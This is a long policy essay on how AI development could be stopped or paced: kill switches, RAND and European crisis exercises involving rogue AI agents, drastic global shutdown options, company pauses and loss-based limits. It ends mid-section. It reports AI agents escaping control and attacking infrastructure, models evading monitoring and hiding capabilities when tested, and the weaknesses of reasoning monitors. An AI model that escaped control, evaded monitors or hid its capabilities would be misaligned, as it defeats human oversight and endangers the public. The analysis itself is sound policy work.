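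ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes separate switches for companies, governments and the whole world. A leader with evidence that systems above a certain size were catastrophically dangerous would alert other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems near that size. To keep the arrangement working, every advanced AI service would go offline for five minutes every six months. Learning whether the switches work is well worth ten minutes offline a year. A drill would show less about whether governments would obey a real alarm from a rival that might be mistaken or seeking an advantage.

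| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer; a court if the state sues | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Training, and all copies the developer controls |
| Sobel's amendment | A British minister, with later court review | Reasonable grounds to believe AI has contributed to a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | A data centre or an AI system in it |
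| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | Whatever the licensing rules require | Chips without a valid licence |
| ControlAI's international switch | World leaders, after an alert from one of them | Evidence that systems of a certain size are catastrophically dangerous | All AI systems near that size |

### The robot insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to find out what officials would want to do in such an emergency. Its "Infinite Potential" series puts players in the roles of the US president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

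In the first half of the game, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to seize factories, and their goals are unknown.

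Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and disconnect critical infrastructure, but they thought the US government would be bad at this. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors. They also expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the exercise because the agents had spread so far. They still wanted to counterattack, and considered options ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

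Some players feared that shutting down infrastructure would do great harm, and asked for estimates of the economic and social damage. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

These results are a fairly good guide to what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but a poor guide to what they would do. Each game lasted two hours, nobody had to prepare, and no player risked losing an election or a war. Eleven of the 17 officials took part in the same run, so analysts outnumbered them in the other three. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions rather than votes or how long decisions took. No country in the scenario stood to gain by leaving the agents running, which removed one of the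 main reasons for waiting.

### A dangerous model with government backing

Three later exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, tested a more awkward choice (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer.

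To act against the company, a national asset, the officials had to admit that the government had failed to supervise it and accept the political and economic damage. They also had no independent way to test the model, so they depended on the developer's account of the danger. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found that real companies and governments also lacked a clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency.

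In the second half of the European game, another developer released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer contain the danger by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. A cabinet that had accepted serious political damage to restrict FlowGPT would have gained little from doing so, and officials who foresaw such a release would have had less reason to act.

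The game was about criminals using a model, so it is only indirect evidence about a system that nobody controls. But it suggests that a government's financial stake in a company could delay a shutdown even without a foreign rival, much as the Pentagon's reliance on Claude delayed its removal.

### Not knowing who attacked

In the robot insurgency games, the players' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they thought AI agents had escaped control, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its cooperation.

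A simple example shows why this would delay a decision. Suppose officials suspect that either China or a runaway AI system is behind an attack. The right response is worth 100 units and the wrong one loses 100. Investigators can identify the attacker in a week, but the attack does 30 units of damage in the meantime, so waiting is worth 70. Responding at once beats waiting only if officials are over 85% sure who is responsible. If the attack does 60 units of damage in that week, the threshold falls to 70%.

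A week may be realistic, since OpenAI took that long after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible, even though it had the agents' records. A government would have to get those records from a company, which might be slow to admit that its own system was responsible.

The RAND players said they would favour more aggressive and preventive action if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming. A government might therefore respond before it knew who was responsible. To reduce that risk, the players looked for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. A government could take these steps during the week of investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another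 exercise, in Washington, that also gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

### Remedies that would harm everyone

If an AI system spread around the world, a shutdown in one country would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examined three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. The United States could set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics and power grids. It could try to shut down the global internet. Or it could release specialised AI programs to compete with the runaway system or hunt it down.

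Vermeer expected "massive collateral damage" from the nuclear option, though he gave no total in lives or money. He calculated that it would take about 150 explosions to produce a strong pulse over just a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might think the United States was attacking them and retaliate. An internet shutdown would cause massive economic harm and disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces. People would also lose the network they would need to organise a response. The specialised programs would do less damage, but nobody has built them, and they might themselves escape control.

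Vermeer doubted that any of these measures would work reliably. He thought the nuclear option would make sense only against a threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government, and only if it damaged the AI system more than it damaged people's ability to fight back. His findings apply only to the most extreme cases because he deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would usually be better if officials knew where the system was running.

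Even if one of the drastic measures would work, each government would have reason to hope that another would use it. Whoever acted, all countries would suffer much of the damage and benefit if the AI system stopped. But the government that acted would also face retaliation and blame. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, except that the remedy also harms the countries that don't act.

Suppose that stopping the system is worth 100 units to each of five governments, and that any government that acts loses 20 through retaliation and blame. If the remedy does no other harm, Diekmann's formula gives about a 13% chance that nobody acts. If it also does 60 units of damage to every country, each government gains only 40 when somebody acts, and the chance rises to about 42%. If the damage is 85, no government acts, because each would gain 15 if another did it but lose 5 if it did so itself. Real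 governments might act more readily than the formula predicts, as people did in the laboratory experiments. But the formula also leaves out a reason to wait, which is that a less destructive remedy might turn up.

Governments might also disagree about the danger. A government that thought the remedy was worse than the AI system would try to stop others from using the remedy, perhaps by threatening retaliation. That would make it riskier for them to act.

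Vermeer recommends that countries plan together beforehand, so that each could quickly take smaller measures on its own territory. This would reduce the shared damage and the risk that one government would have to act for all. In every run of the robot insurgency exercise, players wanted a private channel to China for the same purpose. The European officials tried to negotiate with other countries after their crisis had begun, but found the talks too slow to help.

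## AI companies' moves to slow down in 2026

Few governments have tested ways to stop a dangerous AI system, so much depends on whether AI companies slow down voluntarily. In 2026 their employees and executives asked governments to slow the whole industry, promised new safeguards of their own, and sometimes held back work that would have helped them compete. Holding back work is better evidence of how much a company will give up, because it gives rivals time to catch up, whereas a company loses almost nothing by asking for rules.

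### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They called on Washington to back international plans to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. The employees wanted help building the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or promise that their own companies would slow down.

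The list had 1,134 signatories when akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy on the first day, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). All the signatories worked at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 stayed anonymous, perhaps because they thought signing openly could hurt them at work.

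The signatories argued that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal note that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The companies' own staff thus see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that also gives each company an excuse to wait for the government. The signatories' claim was too strong as a general one, since OpenAI paused some training that summer and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back more work in the autumn. But those measures were short or partial, and the signatories may well be right about a longer slowdown.

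Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

### Amodei's three steps

OpenAI's leaders made similar appeals in early September. Pachocki wrote that the time called for "extreme caution" and that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Within days, at a staff meeting, Sam Altman raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI also says that it unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

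That same month, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now. He wrote that AI had been helping to build its successors since the summer, and that this process could outrun people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

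Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

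Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with some. Evaluators do not slow training by themselves, so Anthropic gave up some privacy but little of its competitive position. They are mainly useful because they could later confirm a slowdown. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and saw only the period that the company chose. Permanent evaluators would be more likely to see a company decide to continue a risky run as it happened.

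Anthropic could not take the remaining steps alone. Only governments can make agreements with China, and a company that negotiates a slowdown with its rivals may break antitrust law. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A pact to delay new models could look like a restriction on output. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had just suggested.

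Another article in Lawfare proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation, as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Such guidance might not cover an agreement to train more slowly, which goes well beyond research.

The law makes a conditional pause harder to arrange. A company that offers to stop if its rivals stop may be proposing an illegal agreement. Stopping alone is legally safer, but the company then bears the whole loss. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

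### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps the company had taken or would take alone. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

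Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company would postpone the training further if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

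OpenAI's pauses had followed escapes by its own agents, so it had problems to fix. Anthropic had less obvious need to stop, and in August it had said it would not have to pause its most capable models. Anthropic may have accepted the delay more easily because OpenAI had already lost time that autumn.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will make much difference to safety. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group's model predicts that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods in smaller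 experiments, and the run that begins in January can benefit from what they learn.

The 14-day wait may matter more, because it limits how each new model can be used to speed up work on the next. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland gives rough medians for both versions, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
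|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's own wait is about a fifth as long as the one Amodei recommends for everyone. This is roughly what the theory would predict for a company that would make a large sacrifice if its rivals had to as well, but only a small one alone.

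Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay. It could use up much of Anthropic's lead and still do little to postpone dangerous AI, which is why stopping alone is unattractive in the prisoner's dilemma. They disagree more deeply about what to do next. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement.

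The pause in releases costs Anthropic sales, but it need not slow the company's research. On 4 December Anthropic published figures that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures. Anthropic's researchers may still be able to use such models after the 14-day wait, so a pause in releases can widen the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about.

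### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's account of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

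They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh but fair to the post as it stands, because a company could accept both principles and change nothing until somebody set a numerical limit.

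Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had come closer to supplying one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is the natural one.

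He proposed that companies commit to staying below a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For example, before crossing the limit they might have to develop a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expected today's monitors to become less reliable as models improved.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same number of calculations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations to train, which would have put them below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes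 Tenobrus of METR, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. A limit of 0.7 per token would stop the second company but not the first. The companies could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would first have to agree on the text.

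### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low a model's loss may go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

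Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Limiting only pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI had reported something similar about the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

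Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the overall ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The added measures would catch models like o3 that a limit on loss would miss. But Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate, so Kaplan is right to keep it.

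### The White House Accord

On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know what standards to apply.

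These deadlines do not require any company to train more slowly, but they could make a later slowdown easier to verify if the auditors can see training as well as paperwork. The accord also brings in companies that had promised much less than Anthropic. However, all six companies are American. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline might face little more than embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

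### What a rival can check

A company deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals have actually done. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A company that meant to keep racing could still make a cheap-talk promise to slow down, so its rivals learn little from the promise.

| Move | Kind | What the company gives up | What a rival can check |
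|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Request | Almost nothing | Only who signed |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Promise, since begun | Some privacy | Whatever the evaluators may publish |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Act | At least six weeks | Very little directly |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | Act | Sales of new models | Whether a new model goes on sale |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promise | Two weeks' use of each new model in research | Very little directly |
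| OpenAI's September pause | Act | Training and testing time | Very little directly |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Request | Nothing until there is a number | Nothing yet |
| Publishing loss figures | Act | Secrecy about progress | That the figures exist, but not that they are right |
| White House Accord | Promise | Money and some privacy | Whether each company has hired an auditor |

Anthropic gave up the most by delaying pretraining, but that delay is among the hardest of its moves for a rival to check. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one model and been ready to spend several weeks on its later training anyway. The unreleased November model, which has a much lower loss than earlier ones, makes this more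 plausible. However, a company with enough computers could start pretraining the next model while it finished the last, so the pause might still be a real delay.

Anthropic would take a considerable risk by lying about the delay. An employee or the embedded evaluators might expose the lie, and because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, investors could sue it for misleading them about something important. These risks give the announcement some credibility, but a rival would still have to take Anthropic's word for how much the delay slowed its work.

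So far rivals have followed each other mainly in what they disclose. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though he knew they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's within two weeks. This resembles the small exchanges that Jervis recommended. There is no sign yet that another company has matched Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait, but both were only days old in early December, so rivals had had little time to respond.

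The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This protects OpenAI from being exploited, but one careless competitor could then lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

### Safety and self-interest

Some critics think the companies are asking for a slowdown that would suit them. Siddiqui (2026) observes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training models and serving customers require the same kinds of chips, so a joint pause could have freed chips for paying users without letting a rival get ahead. But OpenAI's own pause that month shows it was also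 willing to stop some work without an agreement.

Companies in the lead have a more general reason to favour a joint slowdown, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would help them stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The choice of measure also affects which companies gain an advantage. An unadjusted limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, and Kaplan's figures come from a score that Anthropic calculates itself. Even if both companies are acting in good faith, an outside body would be better placed to decide what to measure.

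In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which the company competes at the frontier, adopts good safety practices and makes rivals want to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that other companies usually take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

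This could be an effective way to spread practices that are easy to adopt. OpenAI faced similar pressure in the summer, when safety staff were leaving. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic makes its rivals race faster by competing to build superintelligence, and that its safety practices are still far from good enough to justify this. Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company can encourage better practices from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up more than six weeks of its lead and still have some of the influence it cites to justify staying in front.

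## The argument over whether one company should stop first

In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued publicly about whether a careful company should stop building more capable models while its rivals continue. Most wanted the leading companies and countries to pause together. They disagreed about whether one company's example would make a joint pause more likely or only give its lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic had warned in June that a slowdown by one party could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept advancing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

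### Alexander's fallback

The blogger Scott Alexander started the dispute on 31 October with *Against SURA* (2026). He sorted proposals for surviving the arrival of superintelligence into two groups. Plan A is a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which researchers could work on alignment or on ways to raise human intelligence. Plan C applies if the world can't agree on such a pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as they stayed ahead of the next company, and use the time for alignment research. Just before the others caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was safe.

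Alexander calls this burning the lead. He wants it to happen as late as possible, because AI systems on the brink of superintelligence could then help with the research. He admits the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race cannot be stopped. The time available depends on who is ahead. One careful company with a six-month lead would have six months, and two companies jointly two months ahead would have two.

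SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander uses the name for the view that this is the only ethical course, when its supporters have no plan for what happens if others keep racing. He says they make three demands. A company that understands the danger must stop whatever its rivals do. Its employees should resign, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. A country that understands the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to continue. He objects that people are giving up the chance to carry out Plan C well for at most a tiny improvement in the chance of Plan A.

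In a hypothetical calculation, the premise that matters most is how much a careful leader improves the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 90% of the time. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 50% if a careful company leads and 30% if a careless one does. With the careful company leading, the overall chance of a good outcome is 58%. If that company stops and loses its lead, the chance of a global pause would have to rise from 20% to about 47% to make up for it. If the chance of a good outcome under a careless leader were 45%, so that a careful leader added only 5 percentage points instead of 20, a rise to about 29% would be enough.

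Alexander's case is therefore strongest if careful companies are much safer than their rivals. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives a reason to think they could be. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training, or by delaying whenever a situation looks risky. They can afford to do this only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks that AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so he sees little reason to spend the lead yet. (A company called Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.)

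However, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a company that stops alone will probably be overtaken before it solves the problem, but so will the companies that carry out Plan C. Short leads are therefore a good reason to seek an international agreement, but they give little reason to choose Plan C over stopping alone.

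### The duty not to build it

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied on 2 November that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too, unless they have a very good reason not to. This is close to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but he thinks building such a system looks wrong by a deontologist's standards.

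An argument from duty does not depend on what rivals do, so the payoffs in the earlier examples could not refute it. Alexander objects to the results of acting on it. If a careful company's withdrawal makes a disaster more likely, its staff will have avoided doing wrong themselves but left everyone else in more danger. The duty also applies less clearly to some people than to others. An engineer who trains more capable models is plainly helping to build dangerous systems. A safety researcher at the same company may be making those systems less dangerous, although the company may also use that work to justify going faster.

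Mowshowitz argues from consequences as well as duty. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. But he thinks the two plans compete less than Alexander believes, because teaching companies about alignment also helps the campaign for a global pause, and public concern also helps a company that wants to be careful. He expects extreme versions of SURA to damage Plan C and reasonable versions to help it slightly, though he is unsure even of the direction. He also maintains that employees who resign and raise the alarm do influence people.

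### Whether the fallback is a race

On 28 November Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more pointed objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. In his summary of Plan C, the careful companies start racing today to widen their lead, and pause only when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. He compared this with an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the AI race, and concluded that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing", because in both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to gain more time before the bad side catches up.

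Buterin argued against Alexander using a distinction from Alexander's own earlier essay on political argument, between tactics that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and tactics that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and that racing fails this test because every company and country can call itself the careful one and speed up. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is crazy.

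He is right about what Plan C means at present. Alexander writes that it benefits from having the careful companies as far ahead as possible. Plan C is supposed to end in a pause, so it differs from an ordinary race only if the companies would really stop. They would have to stop when the prize was nearest and the advantage of continuing alone was probably largest. Each would also have to trust its partner not to continue in secret. A promise made a year earlier would do little to solve this commitment problem.

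*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander repeated that his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one, but denied that people who try to negotiate and fail should press the better side to surrender. As comparisons, he said he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also said he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and stays on X although he wishes nobody used it.

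Pace thinks other comparisons fit better. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A second group is arming to overthrow the government first, and promises to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest its members too. In another comparison, a company that worked on AI safety begins building a doomsday device because it has more upstanding people than its competitor.

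These comparisons differ in how much danger the better side creates by itself. Ukraine would not make anyone safer by surrendering, whereas the second Mexican militia is a threat even if the cartels disappear. The payoff example falls between these, because each company's system causes half of the risk, so a company that stops alone removes some danger but also loses its position. Alexander's nuclear comparison is the closest of his four to the AI case, but nuclear weapons protect a country even if it never uses them, while an unfinished AI system protects nobody. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it unilaterally gave up biological weapons, but an AI company that stops has no such backup.

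### A pause that lapses

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complained that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the proposal to stop alone and had admitted this deep into his own post. Alexander had once made a similar complaint about his opponents. In his imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both slow the training of new models, and an opponent keeps objecting to a pause by the United States alone.

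Irving, an AI safety researcher, described what he considers a good way for one company to pause alone. A leading company would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at more capable models. It would move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others did not pause in response, the company would resume training.

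The company would also define the pause for itself. This is much easier than defining one for a whole industry, because the company can base the definition on its existing teams and projects. It would then offer to work with other companies and countries on a shared definition. A pause on these terms avoids much of Alexander's criticism, since it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues.

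The two-sided example from the background section shows why the right to resume matters. Each side gains 40 if both stop for a whole period, and a side that stops alone loses 15. A side that keeps running while the other stops gains 25 plus its advantage over the other, *g*, which is set to 5 here. Suppose gains and losses are proportional to time. A company that pauses alone for a tenth of the period loses 1.5. If its rival then stops too, each side gains 36 over the remaining nine-tenths. If the rival doesn't, the company resumes and loses nothing more. The pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the rival stops by more than 1.5/36, or about 4 percentage points.

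By contrast, a company that stayed stopped whatever happened would lose the full 15 if nobody followed. If the rival would certainly not have stopped otherwise, the company would need about a 30% chance that the rival would match its pause. The right to resume also gives the rival more reason to follow. Over the remaining nine-tenths, the rival gets 36 by matching the pause, 27 by running against a company that stays stopped, and nothing by running against one that has resumed.

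The plan fails if *g* is 30. A rival that expects the company to stay stopped can get 49.5 over the remaining nine-tenths by running but only 36 by matching, so its best course is to announce a pause and secretly keep working. A company that foresees this will not stay stopped, and it will have lost 1.5 on the trial pause without gaining anything.

Quick detection could make the plan work for a while. If the company discovered the cheating after another tenth of the period and resumed at once, the rival would gain 5.5 instead of the 36 it would get by keeping its word. If the rival could hide its work for two-thirds of the period, it would gain about 37, slightly more than 36. Late in the period, even quick detection would not deter the rival, because it would have little left to lose. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lapsing pause therefore works only as well as the company can check on its rival.

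The example also has only one rival, whereas a leading AI company has several. Suppose the pause achieves nothing unless three rivals all follow, and each independently has a 30% chance of doing so. All three would then follow less than 3% of the time, which is below the 4% threshold even with *g* at 5. But the chances may not be independent, because a second company stopping might make it easier for the third and fourth to stop.

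### Promising to stop if others do

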